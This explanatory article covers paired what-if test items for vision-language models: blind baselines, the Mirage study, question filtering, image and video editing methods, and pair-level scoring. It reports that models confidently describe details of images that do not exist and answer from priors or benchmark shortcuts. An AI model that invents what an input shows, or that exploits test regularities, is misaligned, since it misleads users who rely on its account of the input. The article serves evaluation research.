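# Paired what-if questions: testing whether AI models use their input by comparing an original with an edited version

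## How can a model answer correctly without using its input?

A paired what-if question is a test item for AI models that comes in two versions. In the simplest format, the question stays the same and the two inputs differ only in the detail that decides the answer. Researchers build such items mostly for vision-language models (language models that also take images or video), because a high score on an ordinary benchmark does not show that a model used the picture.

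Suppose a benchmark shows a model a photograph of a bird and asks how many wings the bird has. The model answers "two", which matches the gold answer, the one the benchmark counts as correct. "Two" would be correct for nearly any bird photograph. The model may have counted the wings, or it may have relied on its prior knowledge, or prior, which is what it had learned to expect before it received this photograph. It gets the same score either way. Relying on the prior here is a shortcut, a way to reach the correct answer without using the ability the question is meant to test.

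The usual check is to ask the question again without the photograph. The score a model gets with the question but not the input is its blind baseline. For the wing question it would be close to 100%, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the model used the photograph.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, distinguish knowledge-based shortcuts from statistical ones. With a knowledge-based shortcut, a model can estimate a refrigerator's height from what it learned about appliances. Statistical shortcuts come from regularities in the benchmark. In VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning over video, "2" is the correct answer to more than half of the counting questions. In CV-Bench, which uses still images, books are the nearer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that involve them. No general fact about books explains this, but a model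 trained on similar questions can exploit it.

Ordinary training does little to discourage either kind. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best model that ignores the image has a standard training loss exactly I(A; V | Q) higher than the best model overall. This quantity, the conditional mutual information, measures how much the image V reveals about the answer A once the question Q is known. If 999 bird photographs in 1,000 show two wings and the rest show one, it is at most about 0.011 bits per question, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss, so training on such questions barely favors a model that uses the image over one that ignores it.

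### The Mirage study

In *Mirage*, a Stanford study posted in March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues measured how much of their benchmark accuracy models keep without images. They ran four frontier models of the time (OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) on six benchmarks, once as normal and once with every image or video frame removed. Three of the benchmarks cover medicine and microscopy, and three cover academic subjects and general video. The prompts were the same in both runs, including the instruction to answer from the images. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy when the images were missing.

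The models also seldom pointed out that an image was missing. On a separate set of 200 questions about non-existent images, they confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, gave the number of a Texas licence plate. Asadi and colleagues call such an answer a mirage. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) later found rates of 57 to 75% across 14 models, on a test that also included blank and unrelated images.

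The study's summary measure is the mirage score:

mirage score = (accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images) × 100%

Without images, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 829 of the 1,730 questions (47.9%) in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level problems. With images, it answered 76.0% correctly, so its mirage score on this benchmark is 47.9 ÷ 76.0, or about 63%.

This ratio doesn't distinguish lucky guesses from shortcuts. The MMMU-Pro questions in the study have four options, so random choice yields 25%. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) subtract the chance level from both accuracies before dividing. For GPT-5.1, that gives (47.9 − 25) ÷ (76.0 − 25), or about 45%. The correction can also change how benchmarks compare. For a small model that Ye and colleagues audited, the raw ratios on two visual benchmarks, BLINK and MathVerse, were almost equal at 0.83 and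 0.85, but the corrected ratios were 0.27 and 0.66. One of the six benchmarks in the Mirage study, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions, for which random choice yields 50%, so some of the 70 to 80% certainly comes from guessing.

Asadi and colleagues also overstate one result when they say that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. In their own counts, the gain was larger in at least two cases. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of 1,042 questions correctly without images, or 32%, and 68.8% with them, a gain of almost 37 points. The same model's counts on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert medical questions, give a similar result.

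The effect is smaller after these corrections, but it remains, even in newer models. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) ran Gemini 3.6 Flash on six video benchmarks without the videos. The model kept 51% of its accuracy, or 29% after correction for chance. The corrected figure ranged from 12% to 45% across the benchmarks, which suggests that the effect depends heavily on how the designers wrote the questions.

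ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. In the Mirage study, Asadi and colleagues removed the images from 100,000 of its public training questions and trained a text-only language model on them. The model had 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but on the held-out test it beat all the frontier models and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average.

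*ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o wrote the questions from radiologists' written reports without seeing the X-rays, so regularities in its writing could carry over into the test and help a model answer without the images. The human readers were three radiology residents, who answered questions on 200 sampled cases, and the best of them scored 77.27%. The small model also had an advantage over the other contestants because it had been trained on questions from the same source. The result is therefore little evidence of how machines compare with doctors, but it is damaging evidence about the benchmark, because the text of the questions and options was enough to take first place.

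### Guessing and silent removal

Many benchmark designers run their blind baseline by telling the model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with removing the image without telling the model, using GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks. The guessing prompt differed only in added text telling the model that the image was gone and asking it to guess and give a reason. Accuracy was lower with the guessing prompt on all three benchmarks. Across the 30 subjects of MMMU-Pro, silent removal gave the higher score in 23, guessing in 5, and the two tied in 2.

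Asadi and colleagues suggest that the prompts put the model into different modes of answering. On their account, a model that is told the image is missing reasons cautiously from what the question openly states, while a model that isn't told describes an image that would fit, drawing on associations and benchmark patterns that it doesn't use when guessing. In a further test, just naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy, which gives the explanation some support. But they describe their account of the mechanism as inferential, and the comparison covers only one model. Asking for a written reason may also have affected the results.

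Telling a model to guess can make a benchmark look harder to answer without the input than it is. Removing the input without telling the model causes a different problem, because some models refuse to answer when the input is missing, and refusals are normally marked wrong. In *JMed48k*, Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed the images from 2,579 questions in Japanese medical licensing exams. GPT-5 refused 11.2% of the questions and GPT-5 mini refused 20.3%. Having the images appeared to improve GPT-5 mini's score by 23.1 percentage points when refusals were marked wrong, but by 12.2 points when refused questions were excluded. When the researchers asked the refused questions again and allowed guessing, both models got about 25% right, near the chance level of about 20%.

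How often models refuse to answer also varies by model and question type. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can combine several views of one scene, three models never refused when given no images. A fourth, Gemma 4 31B, refused 293 of 300 spatial questions but only 21 of 700 counting questions. A blind baseline is therefore easier to interpret if it leaves the prompt unchanged, counts refusals separately and states the chance level. Whether the input is removed or replaced with a blank one seems to matter less, since Piercy and colleagues got nearly the same scores with a black screen as with no video.

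Even a careful blind baseline only measures what a model can do without the image, and the model may still use the image when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that the output alone does not show whether a model ignored a picture it received. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images. The first author, Mohammad Asadi, said in Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate* that models "are very good at interpreting images".

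### Deleting questions and writing better ones

One common remedy is to delete the questions that a model can answer without seeing the image. MMStar, a benchmark of questions that should require vision, did this before a manual review. MMMU-Pro began by removing questions that text-only models had answered correctly, but GPT-5.1 still answered 47.9% of it correctly without images. Such a filter removes only the questions that the models used for filtering could answer. Later models have broader knowledge and may have trained on the published questions.

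Asadi and colleagues propose a stricter filter, B-Clean, which evaluators repeat for each comparison. Evaluators run every model without images, delete every question that at least one model got right, and score the models with images on the remaining questions. They can also train a text-only model on the benchmark's patterns and delete the questions it can answer. Asadi and colleagues applied B-Clean, without this optional step, to three benchmarks and three models. The table shows the results for GPT-5.1, with mirage scores calculated from the study's counts.

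| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 without images | GPT-5.1 with images | Mirage score | Questions left after B-Clean | GPT-5.1 with images, after B-Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 428 of 1,730 | 67.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 514 of 2,000 | 41.1% |
| MicroVQA | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 240 of 1,042 | 15.4% |

Around three quarters of each benchmark disappeared, and the ranking of the models changed on two of the three. But guessing alone would have removed many of these questions. If three models choose at random among four options, at least one will answer correctly on 1 − (3/4)³ of the questions, or 58%. When Ahmed and colleagues tested the rule with five models on ten sets of questions, it flagged 61% of the multiple-choice items, while pure guessing would have flagged 70%. Repeating the blind run helps to separate luck from skill. In *Humanity's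 Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of 522 visual tasks, a blind model passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts but only 4 on all three.

Deleting questions also skews the set that remains. On the cleaned MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images provided, although the questions have at most five options and random guessing would average at least 20%. A likely reason is that the filter removed the questions the model guessed correctly from the text and kept those it guessed wrong, so a model that still relies on such guesses does worse than chance. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that the cleaned scores are relative. The scores are valid only for comparing the models used in the cleaning, and adding another model would mean cleaning again.

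A blind run can miss statistical shortcuts that the model has not yet learned. Brown and colleagues gave a text-only model the multiple-choice questions of MMStar and VSI-Bench, and it scored close to 25% on both. After they trained it on part of each test set, its score on the rest rose by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench, a difference the first run did not reveal. Removing questions that can be answered with these shortcuts only partly solves the problem. Brown and colleagues used hand-written filters to remove 54% of VSI-Bench, which lowered the blind score of a model trained on similar questions from 44.7 to 32.0. They warn that removing questions can also create new patterns in the answers.

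The other common remedy is to write "vision-necessary" questions by hand and have people check that nobody could answer them from the text. But people can miss giveaways they don't think to look for. ReXVQA had rules requiring interpretation rather than recall, and board-certified radiologists reviewed samples of its questions, yet a small text-only model ranked first. The wording of an individual question can also suggest its answer. One item in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* asks what physical process created the muddy channel that rescue workers are clearing. The blind model answered "a flash flood or mudflow", which the question already suggests by mentioning mud and rescue workers.

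A filter deletes the bird photograph and a careful writer avoids it, although counting wings is a good test of vision when the number is in doubt. The alternative is to keep the question and change the picture. If an editor adds a third wing and the model gets the same question, "two" is correct for the original version and wrong for the edited one. Ye and colleagues do this with plots of labelled points. They ask for the x-coordinate of the lowest point, and the edited version moves that point sideways, which changes the correct answer from −1 to 6 while the wording and the rest of the plot stay the same.

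## What is a paired what-if question and how is one made?

Designers can present a change such as the bird's third wing to a model in three formats.

| Format | What the model receives | Question | Gold answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | The original in one call, the edited version in another | How many wings does this bird have? | Two for the original, three for the edited version |
| Side-by-side | Both versions in one call, labelled A and B | How do the birds' wings differ between the pictures? | The bird in B has three wings, the bird in A has two |
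| Described | Only the original | What if this bird had one more wing? How many would it have? | Three |

In the separate format, the model is not told that a second version exists. *VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this format for 687 pairs of images. It sends each image in an independent call with the same prompt, and counts a pair as solved only when both answers are correct.

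The side-by-side format lets the model compare the two pictures directly and cover both in a single answer. PriVE-Bench, the benchmark from *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026), gives the two pictures neutral labels that don't reveal which one was edited. Still, asking the model to compare two nearly identical pictures suggests that something differs, a clue the separate format does not give.

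The described format is the easiest to produce because it needs no edited picture. The title of a 2024 paper by Letian Zhang and colleagues, *What If the TV Was Off?*, is a question of this kind. But in the bird example, a model can answer "three" without using the photograph, by adding one to the usual two wings. The described format therefore tests use of the input only if the starting point is hard to guess, such as the number of birds on a wire.

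### Building a pair step by step

It makes little sense to edit a picture that the model doesn't need. For the part of VisualFLIP that uses existing pictures, Zhu and colleagues took problems from MathVision, a collection of illustrated mathematics questions. They compared a model's probabilities for the answer options when it received the real picture and when it received noise instead. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

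D = Σ P(y | picture, question) × log [P(y | picture, question) ÷ P(y | noise, question)]

The sum runs over the answer options y. Zhu and colleagues dropped every question for which D was 0.1 or less. Suppose there are two options and a model gives each 50% when it sees only noise. If the picture moves one option to 60%, D is about 0.02 (with natural logarithms) and the question is dropped, but if the picture moves it to 75%, D is about 0.13 and the question is kept. Like the deletion filters described earlier, this one depends on which model the designers use.

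The designer then finds the detail that decides the answer. For the wing question, this is the number of wings. A mathematics problem can depend on several objects, so Zhu and colleagues had a model list the relevant ones with their positions and properties (for example, a left tray with a weight of 8 kg) and mark any observations it was unsure about. People then checked the list and corrected any errors.

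The next step is to plan an edit that changes only this detail, such as turning 8 kg into 4 kg. The planning prompt in VisualFLIP requires a "freeze list" of everything that should stay the same and a reason why a smaller change wouldn't work. For the bird, the freeze list would include the species, the pose, the legs and the background. The prompt instructs the model to reject the question if no small edit produces a definite new answer.

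Zhu and colleagues use four types of edit, which change a count, a visible property such as a color or a printed number, a position, or a rule. For example, turning a mirror in a diagram of a laser beam is an edit to a rule, because the objects stay the same but the beam ends somewhere else.

With video, designers can also edit the course of events. *From Priors to Perception* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts 828 pairs of short videos into eight categories. Six involve physically impossible events, such as a vase that shatters before it falls. The other two involve events that are possible but unexpected, such as a ball rolling past a row of dominoes without touching them, or a hammer hitting a pane of glass without breaking it.

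The edit doesn't have to contradict the prior. Nobody expects a tray to hold exactly 8 kg, so changing the weight to 4 kg tests whether the answer follows the picture, but a wrong answer gives little evidence of what caused it. In the bird example, the original picture fits the prior and the edited one contradicts it, so answering "two" for the edited picture is a recognizable prior-following error, a wrong answer that matches what is usually true instead of what the input shows.

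Designers work out the new gold answer from the planned edit, before anyone makes the edited picture. Most pairs in VisualFLIP come from program templates, each with a solver that computes the answer from a symbolic description of the scene. The solver computes one gold answer from the original description and the other from the edited description. For the bird, the original description contains two wings, the edit adds a third, and the solver counts the wings in each version. The two answers must differ, and the new one must be certain. "Can this bird fly?" would be a bad question because it isn't clear how a third wing would affect the bird's flight.

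When an image generator will make the edit, Zhu and colleagues shorten the plan to one or two sentences describing what to change and what to keep. They leave out the answers and the reasoning.

Finally, someone has to check that the edit made the intended change and no other relevant one. Zhu and colleagues did this by hand and dropped pairs with blur, faulty edges or an unclear new answer. They acknowledge that they had no numerical measure of unintended differences and did not study how well their annotators performed. Zhao and colleagues had three experts independently check each pair for problems, including unintended visual cues.

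Software can do part of the checking when the location of the intended change is known. In *DiffSpot*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) make pairs of web page screenshots that differ in one element, such as the weight of a font. Their program locates this element and keeps the pair only if pixels changed inside the element's bounding box and nowhere else. This rules out accidental changes elsewhere on the page, which a human reviewer could easily miss.

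### Three ways to produce the edited version

A program can render both versions from a symbolic description. In VisualFLIP, 13 templates produced 515 of the 687 pairs this way. In DiffSpot, Zhang and colleagues change one property in a web page's code and render the page again, which also lets them set the size of the change. An easy letter-spacing item changes the gap between letters by 0.20 of the font size, and a hard one by 0.06.

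Rendering gives the designer the most control, because the program specifies what is drawn and can compute both answers. But a change in the code may have no visible effect, or it may push other parts of the page out of place, which is why DiffSpot needs its pixel check. The larger limitation is that performance on diagrams and web pages may not carry over to realistic 
images such as photographs. And since 13 templates supply 515 pairs, about 40 each, a model trained on similar items could learn the templates.

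Image generators can edit a photograph directly, for example by adding a wing to a bird. Sun and colleagues used GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image to make or edit pictures for PriVE-Bench. The results can look natural and show almost anything a designer can describe. But because the designer controls only the instruction, the generator may also change the lighting, the background or the texture around the edit, and the model being tested could react to those changes instead of the wing. Sun and colleagues also warn that generated images may inherit the priors of the models that made them. For example, a generator that has learned that birds have two wings may not draw a third reliably.

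Edited videos are harder to check automatically than edited web pages. In *Taming Hallucinations* (2025), Huang, Wen and colleagues edit real videos, for instance by making an object disappear partway through. For edits to objects, several vision-language models vote on whether the edit succeeded. But such models often fail to notice these events, which is the problem the project was meant to address. Huang and colleagues partly get around this by telling the model that writes the questions and answers what the edit was. This helps if the edit worked, but if it failed and the vote missed the failure, the gold answer describes something that isn't in the video. For the 600 pairs in their test set, they relied on human annotators.

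The remaining method is to recombine real recordings. For the medical part of PriVE-Bench, Sun and colleagues used brain scans from patients with tumors. An MRI scanner can record the same slice of the brain with different settings, called sequences, which make the same tissue look brighter or darker. Because the scans line up point by point, the tumor region from one sequence fits exactly into a scan from another:

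edited scan = (1 − M) × scan 1 + M × scan 2

M is 1 inside the tumor and 0 everywhere else, so the edited scan shows the tumor from scan 2 surrounded by the brain tissue from scan 1. The patient, the slice and the shape of the tumor stay the same. The model has to determine whether the tumor region and the surrounding tissue belong to the same sequence. A model that relies on the overall appearance of the scan will wrongly classify them as the same sequence.

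The swap doesn't use a generator, and the designer knows exactly which pixels changed. But no scanner would produce such a picture, and Sun and colleagues stress that the task tests visual consistency, not diagnosis. A visible edge around the tumor could also let a model detect the swap without any knowledge of MRI.

*TwinPast* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes each pair by joining two different earlier video segments to the same ending, so that a question about the past has a different answer in each version. In one pair, an earlier shot shows an oven door closing in one version and opening in the other, and the question is whether the door was open or closed at the end of that shot. The shared ending is identical frame for frame and lasts at least 5 seconds, with a median of 30. The question and the order of the options are also the same, so the model can't identify the version from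 the last frames or the text.

The earlier segments are harder to control. Yang and colleagues matched backgrounds, viewpoints and unrelated objects only as closely as their source material allowed, and people reviewed all 350 pairs for unrelated differences and abrupt joins. Some source clips come from collections of edited videos, including the one by Huang and colleagues, so the recombined videos can also contain a generator's flaws.

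### Why the edit must be small but decisive

Suppose a designer replaced the photograph of the bird with one of a dragonfly, which has four wings. The correct answer would change from two to four, but almost everything else in the picture would change too. A model could get both versions right without counting, by recognizing each animal and recalling how many wings it has. If the designer changes only the wing, the model can't get the new answer from the species.

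The edit also has to make the correct answer clear. If the third wing were half hidden behind a branch, a model that answered "two" could be relying on its prior expectations or reasonably interpreting an unclear picture. Zhu and colleagues describe the goal as changing as few pixels as possible while having the largest possible effect on the answer.

A difference counts as small if it stays within the part of the input that the question is about, even if it covers many pixels. The MRI swap replaces a whole tumor, and the videos in TwinPast can differ for many seconds.

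If an edit is too small, a model may miss it even if it relies fully on the picture. In DiffSpot, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 60.5% of the easy changes but only 22.7% of the hard ones, which were smaller changes to the same properties. Across different properties, however, the number of changed pixels was almost unrelated to how often models found the change. No model found more than 26.7% of the changes to color gradients. A designer therefore can't tell from the size of an edit whether a model can see it.

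One remedy is to ask about the detail directly. Zhao and colleagues did this in a small pilot with VideoLLaMA3, which had relied on what usually happens when judging the video of the ball and the dominoes. When they showed it a single frame and asked where the objects were, it correctly reported the gap between them. Its error on the full video was therefore not due only to an inability to detect the gap.

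### Choosing the wrong options

In a multiple-choice item, both versions should have the same options in the same order, as in TwinPast. Otherwise the options could show which version the model has. The options must include both gold answers, so the correct answer for each version is a wrong option for the other. For the bird, the options could be one, two, three and four.

On the edited picture, "two" is the lure. A model that picks it has probably followed its prior, while a model that picks "four" has more likely miscounted. If the only options were "two" and the correct answer, "three", every error on the edited picture would look like a prior-following error. In PriVE-Bench, Sun and colleagues specify both the usual and the correct answer for every item. Errors can also be sorted this way when a question has no options. A language model that isn't shown the picture compares each response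 with descriptions of both answers and labels it as correct, biased (following the prior) or other.

Side-by-side questions need false statements about the difference between the pictures. *VDiff-Bench* (Wan, Zheng and Chang, 2026) gives the model one true statement, two false ones and the statement that there is no difference. Two language models write the false statements by slightly altering the true difference. They may move the change to a neighboring object, reverse its direction or substitute another plausible property. In one item, a small bird near the top of the picture has disappeared, and one false option is that the birds to the left of a plane are missing. A human expert then revises or discards weak options.

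The false statements should also read like the true one, or a model could use differences in style to choose an answer without looking at either picture. *Hallucination at a Glance* (2025) includes a prompt that tells GPT-4o to match the correct answer's wording, structure and level of detail. Wan and colleagues found stylistic differences between the options in VDiff-Bench. A method that used only the options' capital letters and punctuation chose the correct statement 38.2% of the time, compared with 35.8% for one of the vision-language models they tested. On questions about objects that appear or disappear, the method reached 61.2%.

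"No difference" is a useful option because it identifies models that miss the change altogether. For the bird, the prior also leads to this answer, since a model that assumes two wings in each picture will find no difference. On changes to noise, texture, lighting and overall color, the three smallest models in VDiff-Bench chose "no difference" on 51 to 81% of the questions.

Every pair in VDiff-Bench contains a difference, so "no difference" is never correct. A model that has learned this can guess among the other three options, which raises its chance of success from 25% to 33.3%. An option that is always correct is a worse problem. Yang and colleagues found that in one section of OVO-Bench, a video benchmark, "Unable to answer" was correct for all 186 questions they evaluated, so a model that always chose it would score 100%.

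The solution is to include some pairs for which "no difference" is correct. DiffSpot, which uses open answers instead of options, has 500 pairs of identical screenshots and 3,900 pairs with a change, so a model that always reports no difference is right on only 11.4% of all pairs. InternVL3.5 made no mistakes on the identical pairs, but mostly because it rarely reported any difference. It found only 4.2% of the real changes.

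### Origins

The idea is older than vision-language models. In 1972, Terry Winograd published a pair of sentences that differ in a single word, and in 2011 Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs. For visual questions, Yash Goyal and colleagues introduced VQA v2 in 2017, with balanced pairs of photographs that share a question.

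## Why does background knowledge fail on a pair?

In the separate format, the model gets the same question about the bird in two calls, once with the original photograph and once with the edited one. The gold answers are "two" and "three". Without the photographs, both calls contain the same text, so a model that always gives the same answer to the same text can match at most one gold answer. Its pair accuracy, the share of pairs on which it answers both versions correctly, is zero, no matter how much it knows about birds.

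Many models choose their words partly at random, so the same text can produce different answers. Let p(x) be the probability that the model answers x when it has only the question. This distribution is the same in both calls, because the text is the same. If the calls are independent, the chance of getting both versions right is

P(both correct) = p(two) × p(three)

A blind model's probabilities of giving the two gold answers can't add up to more than 1, and the product of two numbers with a given sum is largest when they are equal. The model therefore gets both questions right with a probability of at most 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and it reaches this limit only if it picks each gold answer with probability 1/2. A model that guesses uniformly among k options gets both right with probability 1/k², which is 25% for two options and 6.25% for four.

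Single questions are easier to guess. A blind model's average accuracy over the two versions is

[p(two) + p(three)] ÷ 2

which can't exceed 1/2. Suppose p(two) is 0.9 and p(three) is 0.05. The model then averages 47.5% on single questions but solves only 4.5% of pairs. A stronger prior makes the gap wider. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.005, single-question accuracy rises to almost 50% and pair accuracy falls to about 0.5%.

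These limits hold for every pair, so they also hold for the expected score on a whole benchmark. *Beyond Correct Answers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 48 pairs of photographs. Each pair has a claim about which object is on the left or right that is true of one photograph and false of the other. A model that can't see the photographs and always gives the same yes or no answer to the same claim would score exactly 50% on the single questions and 0% on the pairs.

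The argument also covers models that look at the picture but miss the deciding detail. The two versions share features such as the species, the pose and the background, so a model that uses only these to recognize a bird, then recalls that birds have two wings, gives the same answer twice. Yang and colleagues use this in TwinPast, where the shared material includes the last seconds of the video. A model that relies only on those seconds, the question and the options solves no pairs if it always gives the same answer to the same input.

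### What has to stay the same

Pairing balances the answers to each question separately, which is a stronger guarantee than an even mix of answers across a benchmark. *NaturalBench* (2024) gives an example from MME, an older benchmark of yes/no questions about images. When an MME question is whether an artwork exists in the form of a painting, the answer is "yes" 97.5% of the time, and when the same question is about furniture, the answer is always "no". If both questions were equally common, the answers would be almost evenly split, yet a blind model that had learned the two patterns would be right nearly 99% of the time. In a pair, each question occurs once with each answer, so its wording doesn't help a model guess which answer is correct.

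The wording must also be identical in the two calls. Some benchmarks keep the input and change the text instead. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Movies?* (2025) pairs a true statement about a film with a minimally edited false one, and the model judges each separately. Scoring the two together catches a model that calls everything false, because it gets every true statement wrong. But because the texts differ, a model that hasn't watched the film can still solve the pair if the true statement sounds more plausible than the false one. The designers try to make the false statements plausible too, so the protection depends on how well they write them.

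The two calls must be separate as well. Zhu and colleagues also test a sequential mode, in which the model answers the original and then gets the edited picture with the same question in the same conversation. The model can see its earlier answer, so the two answers are no longer independent. A blind model could take the repeated question as a sign that the answer has changed, and say "two" and then "three". If the original always came first, the 1/4 limit would no longer apply. Seeing the earlier answer can also make a model more likely to repeat it.

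A single question with two pictures leaves another shortcut open, because a model might respond to the picture and ignore the question. NaturalBench guards against this by combining two photographs with two questions:

| | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | Yes | No |
| Question 2 | No | Yes |

Its question accuracy, which is the same as pair accuracy, is the share of questions a model answers correctly for both photographs. Its image accuracy is the share of photographs for which the model answers both questions correctly, and its group accuracy requires all four answers to be correct. A blind model with fixed answers scores zero on question accuracy but can reach 50% on image accuracy by answering "yes" to question 1 and "no" to question 2. A model that ignores the questions can reach 50% on question accuracy but scores zero on image accuracy. Both models score zero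 on group accuracy, while a model that tosses a coin for every answer scores 1/16, or about 6%.

*NLVR2 Visual Bias Analysis* (2019) describes this second shortcut in NLVR2, a dataset in which models judge whether a sentence is true of two photographs. Its designers used the same sentence with different photographs so that models couldn't guess the label from the sentence alone. But the same photographs also appear with different sentences, and if the label tends to stay the same, a model can learn it from the photographs and ignore the sentence.

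### Collapse and prior-following errors

Pair accuracy counts all failures alike. Zhu and colleagues also report the collapse rate, which shows how often a model sticks to one answer:

collapse rate = (pairs with at least one correct answer and the same answer twice) ÷ (pairs with at least one correct answer)

Restricting the rate to pairs with a correct answer excludes pairs the model couldn't handle at all. Two empty responses don't count as the same answer.

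A blind model that always says "two" has a collapse rate of 100% on the bird pair. If it instead gives the two gold answers with probabilities 0.9 and 0.05, it gives the same gold answer to both versions with probability 0.9² + 0.05² = 0.8125. It gets at least one version right with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.905, so its collapse rate is 0.8125 ÷ 0.905, or about 90%. Guessing uniformly among k options gives a collapse rate of 2 ÷ (2k − 1), which is 67% for two options and 29% for four. A model can therefore have a low collapse rate because its guesses are scattered, and the rate is hard to interpret without the pair accuracy.

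Repeating an answer also doesn't show where it came from. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) finds that three LLaVA-family models, when given NaturalBench questions without the photographs, mostly default to "yes" or "no" rather than using knowledge about the object. Such a model can give the same answer to both versions of a question about birds without using any knowledge about birds.

The prior-following error rate is more specific. Sun and colleagues compute it from their three labels for responses (correct, biased and other):

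prior-following error rate = biased responses ÷ all scored responses

The total excludes failed calls. The rate is most useful on edited versions, where the usual answer is wrong and where accuracy, prior-following errors and other errors add up to 100%. The rate can be computed only for pairs with a known usual answer.

### Telling use of the input from random variation

Two correct answers to a pair are always different answers. Yang and colleagues use this to split pair accuracy into two factors. D is the proportion of all pairs that receive two valid but different answers, and C is the proportion of these that the model solves:

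pair accuracy = D × C

When D is low, the model often gives the same answer to both questions in a pair or gives invalid answers. When D is high but C is low, its answers differ but are seldom both right. Random guessing produces this second pattern. TwinPast has 217 pairs with two options, 127 with four and 6 with six, so uniform guessing would give different answers on 59.6% of pairs (D) and get both right on only 29.9% of those (C), for a pair accuracy of 17.8%.

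Yang and colleagues also count exact swaps, such as "three" for the original bird and "two" for the edited one. R is the share of pairs with swapped answers, and S is the difference:

S = pair accuracy − R

If a model draws both answers at random, independently and from the same distribution p, the expected value of S is zero. When the gold answers are a and b, the model gets both right with probability p(a) × p(b) and swaps them with probability p(b) × p(a). These are equal, so correct and swapped pairs cancel out on average, whatever the model's preferences and however many options there are. The model that solves 4.5% of the bird pairs by luck also swaps 4.5% of them. In one control without video, DeepSeek-Flash got both answers right in 22 of 1,050 attempts and swapped them in 25.

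S still averages zero when the two answers are correlated, as long as "two, then three" is as likely as "three, then two". But a single run can land above or below zero by chance. For uniform guessing on TwinPast's 350 pairs, the standard deviation of S is about 3 percentage points, so an S of 2 points would be weak evidence that a model used the video.

S can also be too low, because some swaps come from models that did use the input. For both videos in TwinPast's oven-door pair, the streaming-video system ReKV gave the door's state at the start of the shot instead of the end. It distinguished the two videos but answered about the wrong moment, and the swap lowers its S just as a swap from guessing would.

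### Six invented pairs

The following answers are invented. In every pair the original shows the usual number and the edited version shows one more.

| Question | Gold answers (original, edited) | Model's answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wings on a bird | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | Both correct |
| Legs on a dog | 4, 5 | 4, 5 | Both correct |
| Fingers on a hand | 5, 6 | 5, 5 | Collapse |
| Wheels on a bicycle | 2, 3 | 3, 2 | Swapped |
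| Legs on a spider | 8, 9 | 8, 7 | One correct, different answers |
| Wheels on a tricycle | 3, 4 | 2, 2 | Both wrong, same answer |

The next table scores these answers and compares them with a blind model that always gives the usual number.

| Measure | Invented answers | Always the usual number |
|---|---|---|
| Single-question accuracy | 6 of 12 (50%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Pair accuracy | 2 of 6 (33%) | 0 of 6 (0%) |
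| Collapse rate | 1 of 4 (25%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |
| Prior-following error rate, edited versions | 2 of 6 (33%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |
| D (different answers) | 4 of 6 (67%) | 0 of 6 (0%) |
| C (both correct when different) | 2 of 4 (50%) | Undefined |
| R (swapped) | 1 of 6 (17%) | 0 of 6 (0%) |
| S (pair accuracy − R) | 17% | 0% |

The two models have the same single-question accuracy, but the first scores better on every pair measure defined for both, except R. The tricycle pair isn't counted in the collapse rate because neither answer is correct. The bicycle pair counts as a prior-following error even though the model's answers changed, because "two" is the usual answer and is wrong for the edited picture. Six pairs are far too few for a real comparison, since one more swap in place of a correct pair would make S negative.

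### Where the argument weakens side by side

In the side-by-side format, the model gives one answer about both pictures and there is one gold answer, so a blind model that always gives the same answer can be right. The model can also guess which change is likely, because the format suggests that something differs.

*VLM2-Bench* (2025) includes a question about which object from the first image is no longer visible in the second. A model can tell from the question that something disappeared, so it only has to guess what. VLM2-Bench asks for a true/false judgment on two candidates, "the salad" (correct) and "the ciabatta roll" (incorrect), and requires both judgments to be right. It puts the chance level at 1/2 × 1/2 = 25%. That is correct for random guessing, but the candidates are different objects, so a model that doesn't see the images can get both right every time if it considers the salad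 more likely to disappear.

To prevent this, the designer needs other pairs for which the other options are correct. Suppose many pairs have the same question and the same k options, and option j is correct for a share q(j) of them. A blind model that chooses option j with probability p(j) has an expected accuracy of

p(1) × q(1) + p(2) × q(2) + … + p(k) × q(k)

If "B has one more wing" is correct for 70% of the pairs, a model that always chooses it scores 70%. With k options, every blind strategy scores 1/k only if each option is correct equally often. The designer can also score k pairs as a group, with a different correct option for each pair. A model that always gives the same answer then fails every group, and with four options, a model that guesses at random gets all four pairs right with a probability of at most (1/4)⁴, or about 0.4%.

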